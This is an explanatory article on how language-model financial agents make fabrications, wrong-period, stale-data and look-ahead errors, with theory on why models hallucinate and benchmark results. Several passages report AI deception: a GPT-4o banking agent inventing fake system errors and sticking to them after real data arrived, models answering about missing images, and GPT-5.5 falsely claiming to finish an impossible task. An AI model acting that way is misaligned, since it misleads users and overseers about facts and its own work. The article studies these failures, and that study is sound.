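# False Claims and Date Errors by Language Model Agents in Financial Analysis and Trading

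## What kinds of false claims and date errors do financial agents make?

A financial agent is a program that uses a language model to do financial work in several steps. It looks up company reports and market prices, calculates with them, writes a conclusion and, in some products, buys or sells shares. Its conclusions can be false even when every calculation is correct. The agent may state a figure that appears in no source, attach a real figure to the wrong year, or use information that nobody could have known on the date in question. A reader cannot detect these errors from the answer alone, because a ratio calculated from last year's price looks the same as one calculated from today's.

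### Language models and agents

Lopez-Lira, Kwon and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Language Models and Financial Analysis*, define language models as models that assign probabilities to sequences of text, using patterns from their training data. The model processes text as tokens (words, or pieces of words and numbers). It computes a probability for every token that could come next, a sampling routine picks one, and the program adds that token to the text and repeats the process until the answer is complete. This procedure produces the digits of a company's earnings per share in the same way as the words around them, without opening a filing or consulting a database. The training text also ends at a certain date, called the model's knowledge cutoff, so it doesn't include later results.

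Retrieval fills the gap by fetching passages or database values for the model to use. The surrounding program gives the model tools, such as a search engine, a database of filings, a code interpreter or an order form. To use a tool, the model writes a request in a fixed format. The program executes the request and adds the result to the text, and the model continues from there. An agent is a model that works in this loop and acts on what the tools return.

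*Agentic Trading* (Xia, You and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research up to September 2026, describes a trading agent by four components: perception of market data and news, memory of earlier observations and decisions, reasoning, and execution, which turns a decision into an order. Of the 185 studies in the survey, 80 report how a system's tradable actions performed in a simulated or live market.

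Suppose a user asks an agent whether a share is cheap. The agent retrieves the company's earnings and share price, calculates a ratio, compares it with those of similar companies, recommends a purchase and, if it has permission, sends the order. Each stage uses the previous stage's output without checking it. At an investment bank, the chain can start with a client's message. Shen (2025), in *GenAI on Wall Street*, gives the example of two traders who request the same option on Apple, Amazon and Microsoft shares, one writing the maturity date as 9/30/2025 and the other as 2025-09-30. A model could convert both messages into the same labeled fields for pricing software.

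### What finance uses them for

Most professional use of AI in 2026 does not extend to placing trades. According to S&P Global's *AI Enters the Investment Workflow*, investment teams use AI mainly to summarize research, review documents, find information and monitor markets, and they leave investment decisions to analysts and portfolio managers. In WTOP News' *6 Top Investment Firms Using AI for Asset Management* (2026), a T. Rowe Price executive also mentions reviewing earnings calls and comparing company disclosures. Not all of this software is agentic, but agents are becoming available. In May 2026, Anthropic released agents for tasks such as reviewing balance sheets and drafting pitch decks, according to Semafor's *Wall Street remains bullish on AI* (2026). Investment bankers at JPMorgan and Citi use Felix, an agent from the startup Rogo. Rogo's chief executive claims in Hindustan Times'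 *Wall Street Hiring Dilemma* that Felix drafted a 24-page deal presentation within 25 minutes.

In late September 2026 the brokerage Robinhood began offering trading agents to all of its roughly 29 million customers (Roberts, 2026, *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions*). Customers pick an OpenAI or Anthropic model and tell it in plain English what to do, such as buy a fixed amount of one stock, or check the market every morning and trade when certain conditions hold. They can also cap the size of its trades. Confirmation before each trade is optional, so an agent can act on a figure that no person has looked at. An earlier version of the service let customers connect their own agents, which could see balances, positions and order history, and could buy and sell (The Decoder, *Robinhood lets AI agents trade shares and make credit card purchases*). The US chief executive of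 Moomoo, a rival platform, estimates that agents could execute some 20% of trading volume by the end of 2026 (Hindustan Times, *The AI shift turning everyday investors into mini quant funds*).

### Filings, fiscal years and dates

Many of the figures that agents handle come from filings, the reports that listed companies must submit to a regulator, which in the United States is the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). SEC rules require three quarterly reports a year, on Form 10-Q, and an annual report on Form 10-K that also covers the fourth quarter, as National Law Review's *SEC Proposes Semi-Annual Reporting for Public Companies* (2026) explains. An agent that needs fourth-quarter revenue and has only these forms must usually subtract the first nine months' revenue from the full year's. The quarterly report is due 40 or 45 days after the quarter ends, depending on the company's filing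 status. It contains the quarter's results, management's discussion of them and updates on risks, as Cadwalader's *Revisiting Public Disclosure Frequency* (2025) describes. Companies file Form 8-K when something important happens, such as a merger or the departure of the chief executive.

This calendar may change, because in May 2026 the SEC proposed letting companies replace their three quarterly reports with one half-year report, according to Newsfile's *SEC Proposes Amendments to Permit Optional Semiannual Reporting by Public Companies* (2026). It was still a proposal in late November, when Knowledge at Wharton's *How Would Semi-Annual Reporting Affect Firms, Investors, and Capital Formation?* (2026) criticized it. If a company whose fiscal year ends in December chose this option, its annual report would remain its newest periodic report until August instead of May.

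A fiscal year is the twelve-month period a company chooses for its accounts. It can start in any month, and many companies' fiscal years differ from the calendar year. Some sources name a fiscal year after the year in which it starts, others after the year in which it ends. *FinRetrieval* (2026), a test of agents that fetch financial data, identifies confusion over these conventions as the most frequent error pattern. In its example, an agent asked about the first fiscal quarter of 2024 searches for "Q1 2024" and gets the calendar quarter.

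Fiscal-year labels can mislead people too. *FinVerify* (Guan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lists an agent's comparison of Walmart's fiscal 2025 with Tesla's fiscal 2024 as a failure. But Walmart's fiscal 2025 ran from February 2024 to January 2025, so it shares eleven months with Tesla's fiscal 2024 and only one with Tesla's fiscal 2025. Whether the agent paired the wrong years depends on whether the user wanted the labels or the months to match. The agent could have let the user decide by stating which months each fiscal year covered.

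A figure also has a publication date, separate from the period it describes. *BuySideFlow* (Bo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a test of agents on Chinese investment research, adds two more dates: when a fact takes effect and when a database stored the record. In its example, a fund manager's appointment takes effect on 23 December and becomes public on 25 December. An analysis limited to what was public by 24 December has to leave the appointment out, although the new manager is already in charge.

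Publication dates also matter for guidance and backtests. Guidance is a company's forecast of its own results, which it may later raise, cut or withdraw. A backtest is a test of a trading strategy on past market data. The program sets a simulated date, say 31 December 2025, applies the strategy to choose trades, and then calculates what those trades would have earned. The test is fair only if all the information used to choose the trades was public on the simulated date.

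### Five errors

An invented company whose fiscal year matches the calendar year earned 2.50 per share in 2024 and 3 in 2025. In February 2026, it published the 2025 result and issued guidance of 3.60 for 2026, which it cut to 3.20 in March.

| Error | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fabrication | A plausible claim that is false or has no source | The agent reports 2025 earnings of 3.40 per share, a number that appears in no filing. |
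| Wrong-period error | A real figure in place of the one for another quarter, year or date | The agent gives 2.50 as the result for 2025. |
| Stale data | A figure that was once current, after a newer one has replaced it | In April 2026 the agent quotes guidance of 3.60. |
| Events in the wrong order | Real events in a false sequence | The agent blames the March cut in guidance for a fall in the share price in February. |
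| Use of later knowledge | A decision that draws on facts published after its date | In a backtest the agent buys on 31 December 2025 because the company earned 3 per share that year. |

Fabricated claims, which many writers call hallucinations, have no source to find. The other errors involve real figures and events, so checking that a number appears somewhere in the filings will not catch them.

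These errors can overlap. Last year's share price, quoted as today's, is stale and also belongs to another date. The same number can be right or wrong depending on the date of the question. For example, guidance of 3.60 is stale in April 2026 but correct in a backtest set in late February, where 3.20 would be later knowledge. Bo and colleagues therefore require an agent to exclude records that became public after the cutoff and to choose from the rest the version that the task requires.

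Sequence errors also affect facts that hold for a limited time, such as a company's industry. Bo and colleagues imagine a company that moves from industry A to industry B in July 2025. An agent that uses the December classifications to work out the make-up of a stock index for each date that year counts the company under industry B in March, four months before the move.

A financial agent can use information that was not yet available on the date of a decision. If it filters annual reports by the end of the period they cover, it may base a December decision on a report that the company did not disclose until the following March. The model may also produce an outcome that was in its training text, without retrieving anything. In a backtest, either error is called look-ahead bias.

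### A false ratio from two real numbers

The price-earnings ratio is a company's share price divided by its annual earnings per share. A low ratio means investors pay little for each unit of profit, and many people read it as a first sign that a share is cheap.

Suppose that the invented company's shares stood at 30 at the end of 2024 and trade at 45 now. A user asks for the current price-earnings ratio. The agent finds the 2025 earnings of 3 in the annual report, takes the end-2024 price of 30 from a table of year-end prices, and calculates 30 / 3 = 10. Both figures are accurate and the division is correct, but the ratio is false because the price is out of date. With the current price, the ratio is 45 / 3 = 15. The error makes the share look a third cheaper than it is, and an agent with instructions to buy anything below 12 times earnings would wrongly buy it. *Large Language Models and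 Stock Investing* (Crisóstomo and Mykhalyuk, 2026) records the same pairing of 2025 earnings with a 2024 price in tests of ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Perplexity between April 2025 and January 2026.

An analyst at the end of 2024 who expected earnings of 3 for the coming year could legitimately have divided the price of 30 by that forecast and published 10 as the "forward" price-earnings ratio, with the date stated. The agent's answer is false because the agent presents 10 as the ratio today.

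### Arithmetic mistakes and failed forecasts

If the agent had divided 45 by 3 and reported 16, it would have made an arithmetic mistake, which anyone could find by repeating the division. Repeating the division would not reveal a date error, because 30 / 3 is 10 even if the 30 comes from the wrong period. *Fin-RATE* (2026), a test of language models on SEC filings, lists the two errors separately. A "time mismatch" is a wrong fiscal year or quarter, while a computation error applies the wrong formula or arithmetic to correct values.

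Arithmetic seems to cause fewer of financial agents' wrong answers than missing or faulty evidence does. Guan and colleagues took 190 agent runs labeled wrong in a dataset from the company Snorkel and sorted them by the earliest cause of the wrong answer. In 145 runs, the evidence was missing, wrong or did not support the claim. Another 32 involved a wrong definition, method or interpretation, 8 mixed figures that were not comparable, and 3 used a wrong or unavailable period. Only 2 involved an arithmetic error, a wrong sign or a broken accounting identity. In one run with a sign error, an agent calculated a change in Citibank's pension expense as -27 + 21 = -6 and then reported an increase of $6 million. A language model assigned these labels and no person validated them, so the exact shares are uncertain, but only extensive mislabeling could close the gap between 2 and 145. The count of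 3 is weaker evidence that date errors are rare, because each run received only one label and the category for figures that were not comparable can include figures from different periods.

A wrong forecast is not necessarily a false claim. Suppose an agent predicted in January 2025 that the invented company would earn 3.30 per share that year, and the company earned 3. The agent made no false claim if it called the number a forecast and used only information that was public in January. A correct number can be worse than a wrong one if an agent in a backtest "predicts" exactly 3 because the result was in its training text, since that agent has not forecast anything. Bo and colleagues apply the same rule to stock selection. An evaluator may use later returns to judge an earlier choice, but those returns must not influence the choice itself.

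## Why do language models invent financial facts?

Language models can learn spelling and grammar because almost every sentence in their training text follows the same rules. No such rule determines whether a company's revenue in one quarter was $48.3 million or $48.1 million, and the figure can't be worked out from other text, so a model that has not stored it can only produce one that looks likely. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), three of whose four authors worked at OpenAI, uses this difference to derive a lower limit on how often a model makes false statements.

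### Writing a fact and checking a fact

The limit applies to the base model, which is the model after pretraining, when it has only learned to predict text. The proof compares writing a statement with labeling a finished statement as valid or false. Any model that writes can be turned into a program that labels, which accepts a statement as valid if the model assigns it a probability above a threshold.

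Let V be the set of valid statements and E the set of plausible false ones, with |V| and |E| as their sizes. The threshold is 1/|E|. The labeling test consists half of valid statements, drawn as often as they occur in real text, and half of false statements picked at random. Kalai and colleagues prove that

rate of false statements ≥ 2 × labeling error rate − |V|/|E| − δ

The last term, δ, measures calibration, which is how closely a model's probabilities match actual frequencies. It is the difference between the total probability the model gives to all the statements the program accepts and the share of real text those statements make up. δ should be small after pretraining, because otherwise a simple rescaling of the model's probabilities would improve its predictions.

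The factor of 2 comes from adding the program's two kinds of mistake, each of which affects half of the test. If the program accepts a false statement, the model gave that statement a probability above 1/|E| and will sometimes write it. If the program rejects valid statements, the model gave them too little probability, and in a calibrated model the missing probability must lie on other statements below the threshold. Valid statements can hold little of it, since there are only |V| of them and each one below the threshold holds at most 1/|E|.

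The result holds even if every sentence in the training text is true. Kalai and colleagues expect higher error rates with real training text, which contains falsehoods that a model can repeat.

### A small company's revenue in one quarter

Suppose a small company's revenue in the second quarter of 2019 was $48.3 million. A model might use the company's size and earlier results to narrow the answer to between $40.0 million and $56.0 million. That range contains 161 possible figures in steps of $0.1 million, and 160 of them are false. If nothing in the training text makes one figure more likely than another, the model gives each a probability of 1/161.

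The model gives each of the 161 candidates a probability of 1/161, just below the threshold of 1/160, so the labeling program rejects them all. Its only mistake is rejecting the true one, which makes up half of the test, so its error rate is one half. The calibration gap is zero because the program accepts nothing. The formula puts the minimum rate of false statements at 2 × 0.5 − 1/160, or 99.4%. The model's actual rate is 160/161, also 99.4%. Better background knowledge doesn't help much, because a model that narrowed the range to ten equally likely figures would still be wrong nine times out of ten.

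Kalai and colleagues estimate how many facts are in this position using the singleton rate, which is the number of questions whose answer appears exactly once in the training data, divided by the number of training examples. The idea goes back to Alan Turing, who used the share of observations seen only once to estimate the chance that the next observation would be something new. If many facts appear once, many others probably never appear, and a model can only guess at those. For example, if 20% of birthday facts appear once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthday facts wrong.

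The full result holds with a probability of at least 99%:

rate of false answers ≥ singleton rate − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here N is the number of training examples and |E| is the smallest number of wrong answers available for any question. The term with N lowers the limit by about 12 percentage points for a million examples and by 1.5 points for 100 million. Kalai and Vempala proved an earlier version that left out questions and "I don't know" answers in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023).

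Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, found in simulations that the rate of false statements rose roughly in a straight line with the share of facts seen once. They also deliberately made a model less calibrated by giving extra weight to 312 training examples, about 6% of the total, which in some cases halved the rate of false statements. So making a model less calibrated can get around the limit, as the δ in the formula implies. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) also makes the result conditional on calibration.

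The theorem does not fit company revenue exactly. It assumes that each correct answer is random and unrelated to the others, but one quarter's revenue usually resembles the last. A listed company's figure also tends to appear more than once, in the earnings release, the quarterly report, and again a year later as a comparison. The singleton rate therefore doesn't give an error rate for small companies. But the reasoning suggests that models should recall a figure that appeared in thousands of articles more reliably than one that appeared in two or three filings.

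In *Beyond the Reported Cutoff*, Shah, Ye and colleagues (2025) found this pattern in annual revenue. They asked models 197,011 questions about 17,621 US-listed companies, covering 1980 to 2022, without giving them any documents. For a company with ten times the market value, the odds of a correct answer were 2.7 times as high with Llama-3-70B and 2.5 times as high with GPT-4o, both 2024 models. With Llama-3-70B, that would raise a 30% success rate to about 54%. The researchers counted any figure within 10% of the true one as correct, so some correct answers may be lucky guesses.

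The argument is less informative about date errors. Kalai and colleagues count any plausible false statement as an error, so they treat last year's revenue presented as this year's the same as an invented number. They also exclude mistakes that depend on context missing from the question, such as whether "phones" means cellphones or landlines. The argument therefore doesn't cover confusion between fiscal and calendar quarters when the user doesn't specify which to use.

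The limit also does not make fabrication inevitable in a finished product. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program would never fabricate if it answered only from a fixed database and a calculator, and replied "I don't know" to everything else. The statistics explain why a guess about an obscure company is usually wrong, but not why a model guesses when it could decline to answer.

### Tests that reward guessing

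After pretraining, developers train a model to follow instructions and act as an assistant. This stage, called post-training, can teach the model to decline to answer. Kalai and colleagues argue that standard tests discourage this, because most give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model has a 60% chance of giving the correct revenue figure, it scores 0.6 points on average by answering and 0 by declining. Even with a 1% chance, answering scores higher on average. Of the ten widely used tests the researchers examined, nine used this grading and one could give partial credit for admitting uncertainty.

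They propose stating a confidence threshold, t, in the instructions. A correct answer still earns 1 point and "I don't know" earns 0, but a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. A model with confidence p then expects

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

points from answering, which is above zero only if p is greater than t. At t = 0.75 a wrong answer costs 3 points. (The paper prints 2 for this case, but its own formula gives 3.) For a model that is 60% sure, the rules compare as follows:

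| Rule | Cost of a wrong answer | Expected score from answering | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 0 | 0.6 | Answer |
| t = 0.5 | 1 | 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 | Answer |
| t = 0.75 | 3 | 0.6 − 1.2 = −0.6 | Decline |
| t = 0.9 | 9 | 0.6 − 3.6 = −3.0 | Decline |

The choice of scoring rule can reverse the ranking of two models. *AI assistants often write confident analyses of documents they never received* (Hetzscholdt, 2026), an essay credited to the language model Claude, gives a secondhand account of OpenAI's results on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. According to the essay, o4-mini answered 24% of the questions correctly, got 75% wrong and declined 1%. Its successor, gpt-5-thinking-mini, answered 22% correctly, got 26% wrong and declined 52%. By accuracy alone, the older model is slightly ahead. With one point per correct answer and a penalty of 3 points per error, it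 would score −201 per 100 questions, against −56 for the newer one.

Newer models don't all decline to answer this often. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* reports 46% accuracy and a 49% hallucination rate on SimpleQA for a version of GPT-5 from August 2025, and 44% and 52% for the October version. If both rates are shares of all questions, these versions left only about 5% and 4% unanswered.

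The evidence that grading causes fabrication is indirect. Public tests clearly reward guessing, but it is unclear how much this shapes the training of any particular model. Kalai and colleagues reprint OpenAI's results for GPT-4, which show that before post-training, the model's probabilities on multiple-choice questions closely matched its accuracy, and that the match was worse afterwards. That fits their account, although post-training changes many things at once.

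An older financial experiment shows that models can learn to decline despite such tests. In *Deficiency of Large Language Models in Finance*, Kang and Liu (2023) asked 560 questions about share prices on four dates in 2022. Llama-2-7B-chat answered every question, never gave the exact price, and was off by $6,380 on average. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 declined every question without a tool for looking up prices. With a tool and a single example, Llama-2 wrote the correct database query every time.

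Retrieval does not remove the incentive to guess. Kalai and colleagues note that when a search fails to produce a clear answer, a guess still scores better than "I don't know". A penalty for wrong answers would not stop every false figure either. An agent that takes a price from the wrong row of a table may assign a high probability to its answer, and would then give it even at a confidence threshold of 0.9.

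### A familiar name and an unfamiliar figure

GPT-4 could decline all share-price questions. Declining only the questions about Apple whose answers the model has not stored is harder. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) examined what determines whether Claude 3.5 Haiku answers or declines a question. Anthropic, where the researchers work, released this small model in October 2024.

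The researchers built a more readable copy of parts of the model. The copy is made of units called features, many of which respond to a recognizable concept, such as Texas or a particular sport. The researchers traced which features strengthened or weakened others. Then they strengthened or suppressed the same features in the original model and recorded whether its answers changed.

In one test, researchers asked a model which sport Michael Batkin plays. The model did not recognize the name and replied that it could find no definite record of him. The researchers traced this reply to a group of "can't answer" features, which appear to be active by default whenever a user asks the assistant something. Features that respond to unfamiliar names strengthen this group. When the question was about Michael Jordan, features for known people and known answers suppressed the "can't answer" group, and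 the model replied "Basketball". When the researchers artificially activated the known-answer features in the Batkin question, the model named a seemingly random sport.

This suggests that a model can fabricate an answer when a name is familiar enough to switch off the refusal but the model has not stored the fact. When the researchers asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named a famous paper that he did not write. Several of the known-entity features were weakly active, and the model declined to answer after the researchers suppressed them strongly enough. Without any intervention, it also declined to name a paper by Josh Batson, a less famous researcher.

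A model could fail in the same way when asked for Apple's revenue from one product in one quarter, since the company's name is familiar whether or not the model has stored the figure. Lindsey and colleagues didn't test this, but if their account applies to companies, models should decline to answer less often about famous ones and give more figures about them, both wrong and correct. This seems to contradict the statistical argument, which predicts more errors about obscure companies.

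Shah and colleagues found both effects. For a company with ten times the market value, the odds of a wrong figure were 1.2 times as high with Llama-3-70B, 1.1 times with GPT-4o and 1.7 times with the smaller GPT-4o-mini. The odds of a correct figure rose much faster. So a user who asks about a large company is more likely to get a number instead of "I don't know", and that number is probably more reliable than one about a small company. When the model has not stored the figure, however, "I don't know" is the safer reply.

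Some of the extra errors could come from confusing years rather than from name recognition. A model has probably stored more figures about a large company, and therefore has more years to confuse. Shah and colleagues counted a figure as a hallucination if it was at least 10% off, even if it was the company's real revenue from another year, so their comparison cannot separate wrong-period errors from invented numbers.

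The internal evidence also has limits. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their method gives satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they try, and the cases they published are successes. They often had to change features far beyond their normal strength to affect an answer, and activating the unfamiliar-name features alone did not make the model decline the Michael Jordan question. Their findings agree with earlier work by Ferrando and colleagues, who used another method to find features for known and unknown entities and showed that these affect whether a model treats a question as answerable. The recognition signal therefore has decent support, but the detailed account of how it works rests on a few examples from one 2024 model.

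Name recognition also can't explain why an agent fetches a real but outdated price and reports it. The agent has a figure to report, and it would refuse only if it checked the date.

### Missing files and failed tools

Most financial agents are supposed to take figures from documents, but the text does not always reach the model. Hetzscholdt lists several causes: an upload fails, a scanned PDF contains no readable text, a long file gets cut off, or a link leads to a login page. The surrounding software may pass on the empty result without an error message. The model then receives a request to summarize a quarterly report without the report itself, perhaps with a file name that includes the company and the quarter. It can still write a typical summary, because the request alone makes certain sentences and numbers likely.

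OpenAI tested a similar situation by removing images from prompts and still asking about them. According to Hetzscholdt, o3 gave confident answers about the missing images 86.7% of the time, compared with 9% for GPT-5. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* describes gpt-5-thinking as the successor to o3, so the rate fell by about 90% in one generation.

Both percentages come from tests with missing images, so they don't measure how often an agent would invent revenue when a filing is missing. The size of the drop does suggest that developers can greatly reduce this behavior. OpenAI kept testing for deceptive behavior in later models, including GPT-5.2 in its *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) and a 2026 model in *GPT-5.4 Thinking*. Progress may be uneven across tasks. Hetzscholdt also cites an outside test in which GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have completed an impossible coding task in 29% of samples.

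An agent's instructions can make false claims more likely by ruling out an honest reply. *Is Your Agent Playing Dead?* (Rodríguez, Pozanco and Borrajo, 2026) begins with an incident during a test of a GPT-4o banking agent at J.P. Morgan. The agent had to withhold billing information until the user entered a one-time password, stay in its role, and keep its rules secret. When the user threatened that the connection would "die", the agent replied three times with what looked like a software error, though no such error had occurred. Once the user offered to enter the password, the agent carried on as normal.

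The researchers then built versions of the agent that could not fulfill the user's request, and gradually added instructions that ruled out other honest replies. A second language model played an increasingly frustrated customer. In 360 turns at the four mildest levels of restriction, the agent invented no system faults, though it sometimes revealed data from its prompt or dropped its role. At a harsher level, the researchers removed the billing data and penalized the agent for leaving its role. The prompt mentioned only a customer record that was still loading, but the agent made up a delayed "hand-off" between two systems. In longer sessions at two harsh levels, the agent invented faults in six of eight sessions, in 14 of 240 turns at the milder level and 71 of 240 at the other.

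Rodríguez and colleagues call this behavior spontaneous, but their setup weakens that claim. Each prompt level added to the earlier ones, and two of the early levels had already allowed plausible explanations and hinted at such strategies. The harshest prompts also contained examples and fragments of error messages for the agent to complete. The experiment shows that GPT-4o could invent an excuse when its instructions left almost no honest alternative, but not how often ordinary bank agents do so.

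The agent also invented technical faults, not financial figures. A research template that requires a number in every field might create similar pressure, because the agent could not leave a field blank when a filing is missing. Rodríguez and colleagues didn't test this. If the account is right, letting an agent write "not available" should reduce the number of invented figures. It would not help when a filing arrives intact but covers the wrong year, because the agent would have no reason to report anything missing.

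### When memory and the document disagree

An agent may report the wrong figure even when it has the right document. A model predicts each token from both what it learned in training and the text in front of it, and the two can support different numbers. Suppose the small company later corrects its second-quarter revenue from $48.3 million to $45.1 million. If several documents in the model's training text contain the old figure, the agent could report either number, even after retrieving the one filing that contains the correction.

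If the agent reports $48.3 million anyway, it has used stale data. It could also mix the two versions and produce a number with no source. If revenue in the same quarter of 2020 was $49.6 million, growth was 10% from the corrected $45.1 million and under 3% from the old $48.3 million. An agent that puts the corrected figure in its table but calculates growth from the remembered one would report a growth rate that contradicts the table.

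A language model's memory can be outdated. In Kang and Liu's study, GPT-4, without any documents, matched the stock symbol PERF to Perfumania Holdings, although the company had left the exchange. Supplying text can greatly improve answers. Llama-2-7B-chat's accuracy at matching stock symbols to company names rose from 16.5% to 69.3% when the researchers supplied passages from Wikipedia. Without such passages, FinMA-7B, a model tuned on financial tasks, scored only 7.4%, about half the score of the general model it came from. The errors that remained with Wikipedia do not prove that memory overrode the text, because some passages may not have contained the answer.

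Rodríguez and colleagues tested a related conflict, between new data and what an agent has already said. They inserted the customer's correct balance and next payment into the conversation at different points. At turn 5, before the agent had invented anything, the agent used the figures. At turn 10, after one fabricated explanation, it acknowledged them but kept claiming there was a system problem. In the other four trials, after two to six fabricated turns, it ignored them.

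The researchers ran each condition only once, all with GPT-4o. In two of the four trials in which the agent ignored the data, its instructions also forbade it to take back earlier claims, so it may have been following them. The other two had no such rule and are better evidence that an agent can stick to an invented story after it receives the real data. In all six trials, the data conflicted with the agent's earlier statements, not with figures from its training. To test whether remembered figures also override a document, a researcher could change one revenue figure in a well-known company's filing, ask an agent for that figure, and repeat the test with an obscure company. If they do, the agent should return the original number more often for the well-known company.

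## How often are their answers about company filings wrong?

Even when given the right passages from the filings, GPT-5 with web search answered only about 43% of the questions in *Fin-RATE* fully correctly, compared with 83% to 92% for human experts. Many of the model's other answers were accurate but incomplete. Between 15% and 29% contained a factual error or a contradiction, depending on the task. GPT-5 dates from August 2025. The best agents of late 2026 score about 65% on another test, but its questions and grading differ too much for the two scores to be compared directly.

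### Answers with the right passages supplied

*Fin-RATE* uses 2,472 filings that 43 companies submitted to the SEC between 2020 and 2025. It divides them into 15,311 passages, which average about 2,650 words, and has 7,500 questions, 2,500 for each of three tasks. In the first task, the model answers from a single passage, for example by calculating a ratio or explaining how an event affected the company. In the second, it compares companies in the same sector and fiscal year, which takes 5.6 passages on average. In the third, it follows one company over several years, which takes about three passages.

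Three language models graded every answer as correct, partial or incorrect. A correct answer was fully accurate and complete, a partial one left out key information but made no factual mistake, and an incorrect one contained a factual error or contradiction. The table shows the published counts converted to percentages.

| Task | Who answered | Correct | Incomplete | Factual error or contradiction | Off-topic or empty |
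|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One passage | GPT-5 with web search | 42.96% | 41.44% | 15.36% | 0.24% |
| One passage | Human experts | 92.40% | 6.88% | 0.72% | 0% |
| Several companies | GPT-5 with web search | 43.64% | 27.32% | 28.64% | 0.40% |
| Several companies | Human experts | 82.68% | 14.80% | 2.52% | 0% |
| Several years | GPT-5 with web search | 43.52% | 31.64% | 23.68% | 1.16% |
| Several years | Human experts | 85.88% | 12.52% | 1.60% | 0% |

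GPT-5 was correct about equally often in all three tasks, but it made nearly twice as many factual errors when it compared companies as when it read a single passage. Its error rate was 11 to 21 times that of the experts. Most other models gave far fewer correct answers in the harder tasks. The average share of correct answers for all 17 models fell from 28.8% on one passage to 10.1% across companies and 14.4% across years. (The paper's abstract gives these two drops in the wrong order.) GPT-4.1 scored one to two points lower with web search than without it in every task.

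The three models that graded the answers, DeepSeek-V3.2, Qwen3-235B and GPT-5, were also among those tested, so each may have favored its own answers. DeepSeek-V3.2 also wrote the questions and reference answers. It and Qwen3-235B then discarded any that either model found faulty, and people checked the rest. Writing and grading the questions gave DeepSeek-V3.2 no obvious advantage, since it scored no higher than about 20% in any task. Favoritism is harder to rule out as a reason for GPT-5's lead. The experts' scores at least suggest that the questions have clear answers and that the judges could recognize them.

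Completeness is harder to judge than accuracy, because two good analysts may choose different points to mention. The share of answers with factual errors is therefore a better guide to false claims than the share not rated "correct".

### Invented trends and swapped years

The researchers also sorted the faulty answers by type of error. In the multi-year task, the most common error was misunderstanding the question (35.38%). Models often summarized each year separately when the question was about the change between years. Invented trends made up 8.43% of the errors and wrong years or quarters 5.03%, both higher shares than in either of the other tasks.

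These percentages are shares of the 17 models' combined errors, so wrong years account for 5% of errors, not 5% of answers. An error type counted if any one judge reported it, which probably inflates the numbers. A date error can also create a false trend. In one example about revenue by region, a model found the correct figures but swapped the years, assigning 65% to 2022 and 70% to 2023. This turned a decline into an increase, and the researchers recorded both a wrong date and a false comparison.

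Another answer similarly confused two companies. It credited Cadiz with Houston's improved liquidity, although Cadiz's cash position had worsened, and it used data from 2021 in an analysis of 2020. In a third answer, the model made up a company's current ratios (short-term assets divided by short-term debts) instead of calculating them from the balance sheet. The made-up ratios changed in the opposite direction from the real ones.

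Models invented the most details when comparing companies. Across 42,500 answers, the researchers counted 22,885 cases in which a model attributed something false or unsupported to a company. A reader could easily miss such an error if the detail is true of the other company in the comparison.

Special training in finance helped only with single passages. Fin-R1, a model trained for financial reasoning, had the highest score on that task, at 57.48%, but scored only 3.32% across companies and 9.72% across years. The four finance models averaged 23.91% on one passage and 1.27% across companies. The researchers attribute this to training on single documents, which they think teaches a model typical financial phrases and number patterns, so that it replaces a missing fact with whatever usually appears there.

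This explanation fits the large number of invented details, but the test doesn't isolate the effect of financial training. Fino1-14B, one of the finance models, fell from 30.68% to 1.64%, while Qwen3-14B, a general model of the same size, fell from 26.40% to 1.68%. The drop may therefore have more to do with small models and long inputs than with financial training. Two of the finance models also gave off-topic or empty replies to about half the company questions, which is a different failure from giving a convincing false figure.

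### When the software must find the passages

In practice, an agent has to find the passages it needs. The researchers therefore took 500 questions from each task and gave four models the five passages that a search program ranked highest. GPT-5 scored highest on all three tasks, with 26.2% on single-passage questions, 10.8% on questions across companies and 18.8% on questions across years. Fin-R1 had scored 57.48% when given the right passage, but it scored at most 10.8% on the same task with the search results.

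The search method affected which errors were likely. BM25, a standard keyword method, ranks passages by the words they share with the question and gives rare words more weight. In the multi-year task, it found evidence from the right year 94.3% of the time, compared with 74.7% for a method that used a model adapted to finance to compare the meaning of texts. A company's risk section may barely change from one year to the next, but keyword search can use the date to tell the versions apart.

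Finding the right year was not enough for multi-year questions, which required roughly three passages each. The ten passages that BM25 ranked highest contained only 1.2 of these on average. For company comparisons, searching by meaning found evidence on more than one company in 23.8% of cases, compared with 10.4% for BM25. Combining the two methods gave worse results than BM25 alone in all three tasks, because their lists had almost no passages in common and merging them pushed good passages down the ranking.

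Most of the drop in accuracy comes from missing evidence. In the company task, the search found none of the required passages for 75% of questions. But the procedure was fixed and allowed only one search. An agent can notice that a company is missing, search again and open the whole filing, so the scores below 27% are weak evidence of what a current agent can do.

### Scores of agents in 2026

The Finance Agent Benchmark, from the evaluation company Vals AI, lets models look up filings in the SEC's database, search the web, open pages and query the text they have downloaded. On the original 2025 version, OpenAI's o3 scored 48.3% at an average cost of $3.69 per answer, according to The Decoder. By May 2026, Claude Opus 4.7 led Vals AI's *Finance Agent v1.1* with 64.37%.

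Better models may not explain all of that increase. For version 1.1, finance experts reviewed the questions again, and Vals AI changed the search engine, the instructions and the model that graded the answers. It also replaced many relative dates, such as "last three quarters", with explicit ones. An agent that interpreted the old wording differently from the question's author could have lost points without misreading any filing.

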